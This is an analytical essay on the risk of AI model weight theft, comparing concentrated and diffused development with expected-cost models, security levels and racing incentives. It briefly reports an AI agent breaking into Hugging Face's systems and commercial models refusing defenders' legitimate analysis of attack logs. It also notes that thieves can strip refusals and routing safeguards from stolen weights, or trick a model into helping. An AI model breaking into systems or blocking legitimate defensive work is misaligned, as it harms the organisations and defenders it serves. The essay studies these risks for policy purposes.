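A criminal group can do harm with a stolen model even if it falls far behind the leading developers. If the model can break into hospital networks, the group can keep using it on any hospital whose defenses haven't improved. The harm depends much more on whether a dangerous ability reaches someone willing to use it than on who leads in AI.

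The 24 chips in the earlier example would be enough for a serious hacking attempt. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests models by having them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which costs about $85 at the listed price of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The 24 chips could generate that many tokens in about 30 hours. A real attack would be harder, because nobody defends the simulated network.

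### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a theft is the harm it adds beyond what the thief could already do with available models:

marginal risk = expected harm with the stolen model − expected harm without it

How much harm the theft adds depends on what the group wants to do with the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the example of exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the fixes reach users, and researchers showed in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn them into working exploits for about $1,000 each. A group that wants to do this gains little by stealing a better model, because it can download GLM-5.3. If no open-weight model can do what the group wants, the theft may account for nearly all of the harm.

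Having many developers near the frontier lowers the marginal risk from a theft only if one of them makes the stolen model's abilities openly available. For example, if criminals steal a model two months after it acquires a new hacking ability, the theft adds less risk if a developer has already released that ability openly, but not if other developers have it only in closed models.

| Who has the ability | When criminals get it without a theft | When they get it with a theft | Time gained |
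|---|---|---|---|
| One developer guards it, and open-weight models acquire it after 20 months | Month 20 | Month 2 | 18 months |
| Five developers guard it, and open-weight models acquire it after 20 months | Month 20 | Month 2 | 18 months |
| Five developers have it, and one publishes its weights after 6 months | Month 6 | Month 2 | 4 months |
| An open-weight model already has it | At once | At once | None |

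If the ability lets the group do an extra $5 million of damage a month, the theft adds $90 million of damage whether one developer guards it or five do. The other four developers' models make no difference because the criminals can't use those models. If one of the five publishes its model after six months, the theft adds $20 million.

This applies to the first theft. If the thief posts the weights online, the ability is then openly available, and a second theft adds little. If the thief keeps the copy private, another group that steals from another developer may do as much harm.

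A constant $5 million a month is also a simplification, because damage from hacking should fall as defenders fix the flaws. The early months therefore probably matter most. For a terrorist group planning a single attack that could kill thousands, a shorter period lowers the chance of success but doesn't make a successful attack less deadly.

### The lag in hacking ability

How much a theft would improve criminals' hacking depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put that lag at 6–7 months, since GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, matched the scores of the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had found a lag of four months in general capability.

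Open-weight models can lag less at hacking than they do overall, though. CAISI judged that the older GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a four-month-old closed model at hacking but only a six-month-old one overall.

It is hard to say whether open-weight models are falling further behind closed ones at hacking. In July, AISI put the lag at 4 months on short tasks and 7 months on simulated networks, down from 6–10 months in 2025. But AISI warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. In a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder. The longer lag that Epoch AI reported may reflect the April jumps or only a different set of tests.

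Developers of open-weight models have begun to hold some of this ability back. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

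| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But DeepSeek's model was already available, so Moonshot's restraint lowered the best openly available score by less than five points. A thief who stole the uncut version would have gained only that much over DeepSeek's model.

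If every publisher made such cuts, criminals would have weaker tools and the world would probably be safer. But the theft of a closed model would then add more risk, because the thief would gain an ability that no open-weight model provided.

### Why safeguards don't survive a theft

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. At the previous generation's launch in June, Anthropic set up Fable to pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

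These arrangements work because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls. Someone with a stolen copy can leave out the software that redirects queries. Further training can remove any refusals trained into the weights, as happened with Llama 2, and AISI says this is often easy. A criminal who stole Fable would therefore in effect have Mythos.

Fable's release barely lowers the marginal risk of a theft, because criminals can't rent it for the jobs its safeguards block. For breaking into a hospital, their best alternative to a stolen model is usually still an open-weight one. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection in the joint test. A theft adds less risk if criminals can trick Fable into helping, or get access to Mythos by posing as a security company.

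Moonshot's cuts should remain effective after a theft better than refusals do, because a thief can't extract skills that the model never learned. A capable group could try to teach the model those skills using the group's own hacking material, but that would presumably take more work than removing refusals.

### Two companies guarding the same ability

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

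At least two developers therefore have models that can help find such weaknesses, and both are guarding them. A criminal group that stole a model from either developer would gain as much as if the other had found nothing. This case fits the second row of the first table, where extra holders make no difference.

The group might need only a written account of a weakness, not the model. The account would be far smaller than terabytes of weights, and the group wouldn't have to find the weakness itself. Finding it again might take far more compute than 24 chips can supply, but outsiders can't judge this while the methods are secret.

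Two separate discoveries within months suggest that other developers may soon make them too, which would shorten the thief's advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States could also make them. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. These newer standards are designed to resist quantum computers and do not have the weaknesses that were discovered.

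Open-weight models will probably take longer to reach this ability than the 6–7 months they take in hacking generally, because that lag is measured from a closed model's release, and the closed models with this ability have not been released. With a lag of 6–7 months, they would reach it around the middle of 2027, just as the two companies finished. A longer wait gives defenders more time if no model is stolen, but it makes a theft more harmful.

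### The defenders' head start

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why defenders should normally have some time to prepare. At first, only the biggest spenders can afford a new ability. As chips and algorithms improve, training a model of a given quality gets cheaper, and the ability spreads to smaller companies and eventually individuals. The same improvements also let the biggest spenders build better models, so they tend to discover each dangerous ability first. They can use their lead to build defenses, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

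In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 150 organizations early access to a preview of Mythos, and they have since reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot.

A theft shortens defenders' head start. If criminals would otherwise get an ability after 20 months, a theft in month 2 takes away 18 months of preparation, but only 4 if an open-weight model would have had the ability after 6 months. Defenders would still have more compute, an advantage that Pilz and colleagues mention. A group with 27 agents would face companies that can run many thousands of copies of the same model. The extra copies help less than they might seem to, because the attackers need to find only one unfixed flaw.

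A head start also helps little if defenders are slow to use it. The WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread through computers that still lacked a patch Microsoft had released about two months earlier. Clem Delangue, who runs the open-weight model host Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast (reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Delangue is probably right about large online services, which can update overnight, and Papadatos about hospitals.

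Biology may be worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If so, having the better model would not protect anyone, and defenders would have to use their head start for other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether or not the attacker has a stolen model, because the attacker still needs materials. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, so how far open-weight models trail in biology is a separate question.

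### Whom does withholding delay?

A developer that keeps its weights private delays defenders as well as attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. Skilled adversaries and ordinary defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute for the private model. Routes to a substitute include theft, distillation and foreign open-weight models. Withholding gives the adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than the defenders do.

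In Commey's baseline, skilled adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. If the developer publishes the weights at once, the fraction of each group that has the ability at time t only because of publication is

e^(−t / average wait)

Publication helps defenders more than skilled adversaries, but it helps casual criminals most. After one year, it helps 39% of skilled adversaries, 50% of defenders and nearly 100% of casual criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a model.

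A professional gang that keeps a stolen model to itself adds one skilled adversary. If it posts the weights online, it also equips every casual criminal who can run them. That resembles unrestricted publication, which ranked last of the four policies in Commey's baseline. The best policy was to give selected defenders early access and then publish the weights with safeguards. In Commey's model, even removable safeguards have some value because they deter casual users.

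Early access helps only if defenders put protections in place before adversaries get a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders need W years on average to do so and adversaries need A years to find a substitute, the chance of success in a window of T years is

[A / (A + W)] × [1 − e^(−T/W − T/A)]

In Commey's baseline, W is 0.4 years, or nearly five months. A six-month window then succeeds 60% of the time, while a two-week window, the length of Z.ai's delay, succeeds 9% of the time. If easier theft cut the adversaries' average wait to three months, the six-month window would succeed only 37% of the time. A longer window would hardly help, because the chance of success could never exceed 38%.

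These numbers illustrate how the factors interact and are not forecasts, because Commey chose the inputs without estimating them from data. The ranking of policies depends heavily on those inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publication with safeguards came first in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and unrestricted publication in 7%. With wider ranges for the inputs, permanent control came first in 32%.

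### Defenders' access in the two worlds

In a concentrated world, one company decides which defenders can use the best model. It can give those defenders a long head start, but anyone it leaves out has nothing comparable. If a criminal group steals the model, a hospital without access faces an attacker whose tools are 20 months ahead of the hospital's. The company could respond by giving many more defenders access, but only if it knew about the theft.

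In a diffused world where everyone guards their weights, defenders have more suppliers to choose from. That may not help if the suppliers all have similar safeguards, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026 when an AI agent broke into part of its systems. Its staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. Commey reports that the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The attacker therefore had fewer restrictions than the defenders, as a criminal with stolen weights would.

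Open-weight models give defenders a fallback that no supplier can withdraw. Someone attacked with a stolen closed model could respond with an open-weight model that was 6–7 months behind it at hacking, which is much better than one 20 months behind. Criminals can use the same open-weight model, and they don't have to protect anything with it. Small defenders may also be unable to run the best open-weight models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, probably more than most hospitals own, so they would have to rent the hardware or pay someone else to run the model.

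## In which world do breaches cost more on average?

A diffused world has more models worth stealing than a concentrated one, but a thief may gain less from each. Which world has the higher average cost from breaches depends on which effect is larger. Nobody has good figures for either, so any calculation has to start from invented numbers. Such a calculation can't establish how much a theft would cost, but it can show which assumptions determine where the average cost is higher.

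### The basic calculation

The expected cost of breaches is the chance of at least one theft times the harm it does. Suppose thieves have a chance p of robbing any one developer in a given year, and there are n developers whose defenses fail independently of one another. All of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Let the harm be g^k, where g is the gap closed in months and k sets how quickly harm grows with the gap. If k is 1, closing twice the gap does twice the harm. If k is 2, it does four times the harm. The expected cost is then

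[1 − (1 − p)^n] × g^k

In the concentrated world of this example, a single project has a 10% chance of losing its model, and the theft closes a gap of 18 months. In the diffused world, five developers each have a 20% chance, and a theft closes a gap of only 4 months. The single project is safer because it has more money and government help to guard one set of weights. The chance that at least one of the five developers loses its model is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

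| k | Harm of closing 18 months compared with 4 | Expected cost, concentrated world | Expected cost, diffused world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4.5 times | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.27 | 6.7 times | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 20 times | 32.4 | 10.8 |

Losses can be compared only within a row, because the unit changes with k. If harm is proportional to the gap, the diffused world loses more. If harm grows with the square of the gap, the concentrated world loses three times as much as the diffused world.

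A theft is 6.7 times as likely in the diffused world, so the concentrated world loses more on average only if a theft there does more than 6.7 times as much harm. With these gaps, that requires a k above 1.27. Two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about which world is worse if one thinks harm grows slightly faster with the gap.

### How quickly does harm grow with the gap?

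There are reasons to set k either above or below 1.27. If a criminal group gains one dangerous ability early and does a fixed amount of damage every month until it would have had the ability anyway, the harm is proportional to the number of months gained, so k is 1.

But a thief who closes a large gap gets every ability that appeared during it. Suppose frontier models gain a new dangerous ability every two months. A theft that closes an 18-month gap gives the thief nine abilities an average of nine months early, or 81 months of extra use in total. A theft that closes a 4-month gap gives the thief two abilities an average of two months early, or 4 months in total. The first gap is 4.5 times as long but gives about 20 times as much extra use, which is 4.5 squared, so k is 2.

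Defenders lower k again if they adapt quickly. If each ability does nearly all its damage in the first few weeks, only the number of abilities matters, and nine is 4.5 times as many as two. For this kind of harm, k probably lies between 1 and 2, and so does the break-even point.

Accelerating research lowers k further. In the earlier example of two countries four months apart, AI doubled the leader's pace of research every four months until it reached 16 times the normal human pace. At that point, the last 4 months had produced as much progress as 46 months of ordinary research, and the last 18 months had produced as much as about 89. Because most of the progress is recent, an 18-month theft gains the thief less than twice as much research as a 4-month theft. If harm were proportional to the research gained, the diffused world would lose about three and a half times as much as the concentrated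 one.

No value of k describes the harm of losing a race, because the time a theft saves is a poor predictor of whether it changes the winner. For someone who cares only about who wins, a theft that saves 4 months in a close race could do more harm than one that saves 18 months in a lopsided race.

### Does the gap really shrink?

The diffused world does better in the example only because the gap is smaller, and the gap is 4 months only for a thief who already has a model 4 months behind. If all five developers are American and keep their weights private, a thief abroad whose best alternative is 18 months behind still gains 18 months by stealing a model. The expected cost is then 0.67 × 18, or 12.1, compared with 1.8 for the single project. For this thief, competition among the developers only adds places to break into, so the expected cost is 6.7 times as high in the diffused world, whatever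 k is.

How much damage a breach does therefore depends on the thief as well as the industry. In late 2026, even many thieves who have no AI developer of their own can already use models nearly as good as the one they would steal, largely because Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

Some harms don't depend on the gap. For example, a terrorist group may want a single ability that every frontier model has and no open-weight model has. The group could do the same damage with any developer's frontier model, so the k = 0 row applies, and the expected cost is 6.7 times as high in the diffused world. If an open-weight model already has the ability, a theft adds almost no risk in either world.

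A mixture of harms can also reverse the result. Suppose rivalry between states causes harm that grows with the square of the gap, so that the concentrated world loses 32.4 units on average and the diffused one 10.8. If every theft also causes a fixed amount of harm through misuse, the diffused world loses more once that amount exceeds 38 units. This is less than an eighth of the 324 units of harm that a theft causes through rivalry when the gap is 18 months. So even someone who is sure that k is 2 for states has to account for misuse by criminals.

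### Thefts that happen together

The formula assumes that one developer's defenses fail independently of another's. They might not, because developers buy chips, software and cloud services from some of the same companies. The break-ins at Fireworks AI in October 2026 were a small example, in which intruders reached several customers' files through one supplier.

Suppose the five developers' only weakness is a common supplier, and thieves have a 20% chance of getting in through it. Each developer still has a 20% chance of losing its model, but either all five lose their models or none does. The chance of at least one theft falls from 67% to 20%. The table also shows two cases that combine shared and separate weaknesses.

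| How thieves can get in | Chance of at least one theft | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate weaknesses | 67% | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| A shared weakness (10%) and separate ones (11% each) | 50% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Only a shared weakness (20%) | 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Five separate weaknesses (20% each) plus a shared one (10%) | 71% | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| One project | 10% | 1.8 | 32.4 |

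A shared weakness can lower the cost because the thief gets five similar models on the same day, and the last four add little to the first. With separate weaknesses, the same number of thefts is spread over more years, so fewer years pass without one. This benefit disappears if the supplier adds another way in while the developers' own weaknesses remain, as in the fourth row. That case is probably more realistic, because buying cloud services doesn't stop a developer's employees from stealing.

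Thefts can also happen together because the same attackers target several developers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies accused six Chinese firms of running distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which come from four developers. Those campaigns did not take weights, but a method that works against one developer will often work against the next, and that is likely true of break-ins too.

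Suppose there is a 50% chance that attackers have a technique that works 40% of the time against each developer, and a 50% chance that they have no working technique. Each developer's average risk is still 20%, but the chance of at least one theft is only 46%. If k is 1, the expected cost is 1.8, the same as for the single project.

All these figures count only the first theft. If every theft did as much harm as the first, the average cost would depend on the expected number of thefts, which is five times 20%, or one a year. The diffused world's cost would rise to 4 with k = 1 and 16 with k = 2, and the break-even k would rise from 1.27 to 1.53. Whether the thefts came together or separately would then not affect the average.

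That fits five gangs that each keep a stolen model private better than it fits one state that robs all five developers.

### Is a single project harder to rob?

So far, we have assumed that the single project is half as likely to lose its model as each of the five. In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether merging projects would make theft less likely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In a footnote, they define centralizing as either merging all existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one.

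Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why a single project would be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could spend more on security than any one of several separate projects could. It would also probably work closely with the American government and get the government's best protection.

But it would also be a more tempting target. Thieves might attack it harder, and they might start earlier, before it had finished building its defenses. Hadshar and Davidson say they can't tell which effect is larger.

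In the example, if k is 1, the extra attacks would only have to raise the single project's chance of theft from 10% to 15% to eliminate its advantage. If k is 2, the single project already has higher average losses than the five developers, and it would have to get its chance of theft below about 3% to match them.

A 10% risk of a breach can change depending on how attackers respond. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a general mathematical model of cybersecurity in which the outcome of an attack depends on how much the attacker and defender each invest in AI. In the model, more spending on defense can raise the attacker's return on its own spending, because the attacker's AI has more defense to wear down.

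In the simplest kind of contest, the attacker's chance of success equals its share of the total effort. A project that puts in nine units of effort against an attacker's one has a 10% risk of a breach. If the attacker doubles its effort because the prize is bigger, the risk rises to 18%, and the project has to double its effort to get back to 10%. At 18%, with k = 1, the single project's expected cost is 3.3, higher than the five developers' 2.7.

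A 10% yearly risk is also ambitious by the standard in the security forecast for *AI 2027*. Dean counts a developer as robust against a class of attackers if it has a 95% chance of stopping them from stealing its weights within two months. If the attackers tried six times a year at those odds, they would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once that year. To keep the yearly risk at 10%, the developer would have to stop more than 98% of attempts.

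Earlier attacks may do less harm, though. One critic of the Forethought note pointed out that a thief who steals early gets a weaker model, which may be neither dangerous by itself nor able to speed up research much. The authors agreed that this might reduce the harm, but they weren't confident that developers would have strong security before their models became dangerous, whether or not development was centralized.

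### Keeping out criminals or keeping out China

Hadshar and Davidson also argue that centralizing would probably do more to keep dangerous models from weaker thieves than from China. If the weights are harder to steal, fewer groups can steal them. But China is one of the most capable thieves, and it would have the strongest reason to respond to a single American project by trying harder.

The budgets in RAND's classes of attacker, as Dean sets them out, make this plausible. A criminal syndicate might spend up to $1 million and use about ten experienced people, while a leading state might spend up to $1 billion and use about a thousand people on a top-priority operation. If a project raised the cost of a theft to $50 million, the syndicates couldn't afford one attempt, but the state could afford 20.

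A critic objected that making models harder to steal should discourage China too. The reply was that it would, all else being equal, but that the effect would probably be smaller for three reasons. China is more competent than other thieves, so the same increase in difficulty deters it less. It also has more to gain from stealing. And centralizing might increase its motive, because an American project with pooled resources could reduce China's chance of building AGI first without stealing.

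If five developers' defenses fail independently, centralizing cuts the chance of theft from 67% to 10%. The argument about China then requires a very large increase in China's effort, enough to bring the chance back to 67%. A better reason to expect little effect on China is that its attempts probably succeed or fail together. If China can beat one leading company's defenses, it can probably beat the others', so it loses few chances when five targets become one. A gang depends more on finding a developer that has made a mistake, and five developers make more mistakes than one.

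### The weakest link

Another critic doubted that several projects could be nearly as secure as one, because thieves would target the weakest. More projects would also mean more people who could leak secrets or turn out to be spies.

Suppose instead that the five developers are not equally careful. Four are as secure as the single project, with a 10% risk of theft each, and the fifth has a 50% risk. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^4 × 0.5, or about 67%, the same as when all five had a 20% risk. Halving the risk at each of the four careful developers would lower the total only to 59%, while cutting the fifth developer's risk to 10% would lower it to 41%.

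Security varies among real developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. In April 2025, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at the second of RAND's five levels and thought Google might be at the third. Those ratings are old now, but there is no particular reason to think the differences have gone away.

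The careless developer may also have a worse model. If its model is 2 months behind the others, a thief who steals only from that developer closes 2 months of the gap instead of 4, and the diffused world's cost with k = 1 falls from 2.7 to 2.0. This helps against China in the example, but it helps much less against a thief who is 18 months behind, because that thief still closes 16 months.

Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, illustrated the weakest-link argument with invented numbers. If hackers have a 50% chance of breaching a single project, they might have a 33% chance against each of three companies, because they have to divide their effort and each company is a less attractive target. They would then have a 70% chance of breaching at least one. The overall risk would match the single project's 50% only if the chance against each company fell to 21%.

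A rich state might hardly have to divide its effort among developers. According to RAND, a standard operation by a leading state service costs up to $10 million, and such services together carry out more than 100 a year. Attacking five developers this way would cost at most $50 million, a twentieth of the budget for one top-priority operation. The state might still run short of its best hackers, who can't work on five targets at once.

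Scher also assumes that losing any one company's model would be about as bad as losing the single project's, except that it would happen somewhat later. This is right for a thief with no comparable model but doubtful for China, whose own developers are much closer to the frontier.

Hadshar and Davidson disputed the weakest-link argument. They argued that each of several projects only has to be secure enough for the danger its own model poses, rather than as secure as a single project would be. They expected that the American government could bring two to five projects up to RAND's fourth security level, and perhaps its fifth, by providing the security itself or requiring companies to. They admitted that they aren't experts on this and that outsiders might find such requirements hard to audit.

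The example partly supports them. If all five developers reached the single project's 10% risk, the diffused world's expected cost would be 1.6, slightly less than the single project's 1.8, even with k = 1. But one developer that failed to comply could undo most of that reduction, as the careless one does above, so the answer depends on whether the government can enforce the standard on every developer near the frontier.

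### How many people and buildings are there to guard?

An attack surface is all the places where an attacker could try to get in. Hadshar and Davidson point out that part of it grows with the number of projects, since each has its own security systems. Another part grows with the projects' total size, since every employee and building is a possible way in. One very large project could therefore have a larger attack surface than several small ones combined.

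A critic thought this was the wrong comparison. With the same total resources, one project should be easier to guard than three, because security staff would have to check one collection of software instead of three slightly different ones. The authors replied that total resources would probably grow, because a government that centralized AI development to beat China would add a lot of money and people. In their example, three companies with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000 employees.

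A larger workforce is more likely to include a spy. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American developer's most sensitive research were leaking it, roughly the rate of spies among the most important people in the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a workforce of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one spy, and a workforce of 1,000 has a 99% chance.

That favors the three companies, but only slightly, because both numbers are so high. The number of employees with access to the secrets matters more. If the project with 1,000 employees gave only 100 of them access, the chance of a spy among those 100 would be 39%. A single project could probably enforce such a limit more easily than three competing companies, at least if the government helped with vetting. But a spy with access to research notes can't necessarily copy the weights, so these percentages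 are a better guide to the risk of losing algorithmic insights than to the risk of losing weights.

### Comparing at equal capability

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the Forethought note compares the two arrangements on the same date, when the single project would probably have a better model because it would have more resources. The danger of a theft depends much more on the model's capability than on the year. Shah argued that at a given level of capability, the model is equally worth stealing in both cases, and the single project guards it better. Centralizing should therefore make theft less likely. It might also bring each level of capability sooner, but that is a separate effect with its own advantages and disadvantages.

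Shah accepted one exception. China would try harder to steal the weights if the American government pooled its resources to build AGI as soon as possible than if private companies reached the same capability by themselves. The authors replied similarly that a single project would suggest to China that the United States thought AGI was decisive and meant to dominate, so China would be more motivated even if the model were no better.

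Shah's comparison works better for dangers that begin at a particular level of capability, but it also depends on how long developers have to guard that capability. Suppose frontier models become able to help design a certain weapon. A single project far ahead might reach that capability 18 months before the thief would have it without stealing it, while five developers with a smaller lead might reach it only 4 months before. Suppose also that each developer has a 5% chance of losing its model in each two-month theft attempt, which just meets Dean's standard for robust security.

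The single project has to withstand nine theft attempts before the thief would have the ability anyway. The five developers have to withstand two each, or ten in total. The chance of at least one theft is therefore almost the same, at 37% for the single project and 40% for the five developers. But a thief who succeeds on the first attempt gets the ability 16 months early from the single project and only 2 months early from one of the five. If harm is proportional to the months gained, the expected harm is 3.2 in the concentrated world and 0.45 in the diffused one.

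So the concentrated world can lose more even with k = 1, because it has more to lose and must protect it for longer. To do as well as the five developers, the single project would have to limit successful thefts to about 0.6% of attempts, an eighth of their rate. Shah is probably right that it would be more secure, but that large an improvement is a lot to expect, especially if China tries harder to steal the model.

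This calculation again assumes that the thief's alternative is close behind the five developers. If the alternative is 18 months behind them too, the developers face 45 attempts in total, and the chance of at least one theft rises to 90%.

### Average cost and worst case

Two worlds with similar average losses can differ greatly in how often thefts happen and how much is lost each time. In the original example, the concentrated world has no theft in nine years out of ten, and in the remaining year a thief closes 18 months of the gap. In the diffused world, a thief closes 4 months of the gap in about two years out of three. An organization that can absorb any of these losses should compare the averages. A government that might never recover if a rival closed 18 months of the gap should give more weight to the one-in-ten chance of that happening, and may prefer frequent smaller losses even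 if they add up to more.

Warnings about theft often describe the worst case. Gekker and colleagues, for example, write that rivals who stole weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". That could happen to a project that is years ahead, but a developer with a rival 4 months behind does not have years of lead to lose, at least in calendar time.

The worst case also becomes more likely over a longer period. If the risks stayed the same for five years, the single project would have a 41% chance of losing its model at least once, and the five developers between them would have a chance above 99%. Planners for the diffused world should therefore assume a theft will happen, and spend money on limiting its effects as well as on preventing it. Prevention is worth more in the concentrated world, because the most likely outcome over five years is still that no theft succeeds.

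For a terrorist attack, the diffused world may have no advantage even in the worst case. If five private models could each help kill the same number of people, the worst theft would be equally bad in both worlds but more likely in the diffused one.

The gap that a theft closes can vary widely around the 4-month average. Suppose four thefts in five close 2 months, while the fifth takes an unreleased model far better than anything public and closes 12. The average is still 4, but if harm grows with the square of the gap, the average harm per theft doubles from 16 to 32, and the diffused world's expected harm rises from 10.8 to 21.5. That is still below the concentrated world's 32.4, but one theft in five now causes 90% of the harm. A diffused world could therefore reduce its expected harm considerably by giving extra protection to the few models that are far ahead of anything rivals can use.

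## How does the prospect of theft change what states and developers do?

The prospect of theft can change what people do even if none happens. A government that expects spies to copy its best model has less reason to pay for an all-out effort to build it. A rival that expects to get a copy has less reason to panic about falling behind. Both expectations matter most when one project is far ahead.

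### Does weak security discourage racing?

Racing means putting speed ahead of safety and everything else in order to build AGI before a rival does. Weak security might discourage racing, because a loser who can copy the winner's model will soon have AGI too. This reduces both the benefit of winning and the harm of losing. Better security does the opposite, so it could make states race harder.

Let W be the value of winning alone, L the value of losing, T the value of both sides having the model, and q the chance that the loser steals it. The winner can expect (1 − q)W + qT and the loser (1 − q)L + qT. The difference is what a state gains by winning:

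(1 − q)(W − L)

An even chance of theft therefore halves the stakes. If theft always succeeds, nobody has a selfish reason to race. If only one side can steal, the stakes fall by less. With W at 100, T at 50 and L at 0, an even chance of theft by that side lowers the stakes for both sides from 100 to 75.

Investors don't behave as this argument might suggest. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round, when few people thought that any AI company could stop a determined state from stealing its models. But investors make their money from customers, and a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy can't openly sell it to American banks. It may also lack the chips to run the model for them, and the copy becomes outdated. Some investors probably doubted that AGI was near, or didn't think about theft. High investment is therefore weak evidence about how governments would respond.

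It suggests that foreign theft has little effect on the race between companies in one country. They compete for the same customers and mostly don't steal each other's weights, so for them q is close to zero. They may also spend too little on security, because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. A company two months ahead of its competitor might lose its lead by spending three months on better defenses, while a company two years ahead could easily spare the time.

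### When a secure lead allows caution

Better security can also reduce racing, because a leader that trusts its lead can go slower. In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson argue that the United States has less need to hurry the further it is ahead of China, and that good security effectively increases its lead. The same effect appeared in the race between X and Y, where the possibility of theft left X less time for safety work.

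The effect is larger when the leader is further ahead. Suppose a leader in a concentrated world is 18 months ahead and sees an even chance of a theft that would leave its rival only 2 months behind. Its lead would then be 10 months on average, but a cautious leader would plan for 2. In a diffused world, where the leader might be only 4 months ahead, the same risk gives an average of 3 months, and a cautious leader would still plan for 2. Fear of theft can therefore shorten the lead a cautious leader plans for by 16 months in the concentrated world, but by only 2 months in the diffused one.

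Security probably encourages racing while nobody is clearly ahead, since it makes first place worth more. Once somebody has a large lead, security gives them time, though they may not use it well. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that had justified its project as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to slow down at the crucial moment, however far ahead it was.

### Theft as an argument against racing

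In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the likelihood of theft to argue that racing is not in a country's own interest. They think a country might need to be 15 steps ahead to dominate everyone else, not just the first to reach some level of AI, as people who favor racing tend to assume. Such a lead is hard to build if competitors can steal the weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put leading companies at the second or third of RAND's five security levels and doubt that any quick fix could get them to the fourth or fifth. Competitors who were falling badly behind could also turn to sabotage or missile strikes.

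They express the argument as a game between two countries. The numbers are meant only to rank the results by how good they are for the country that is choosing.

| The country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections | 3 | 1 |

On the payoffs that supporters of racing assign, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophes more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because theft and sabotage make a decisive lead less likely. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is only narrowly true, because on the revised payoffs racing still does better against a rival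 that races and equally well against one that holds back. Their case therefore also depends on their claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

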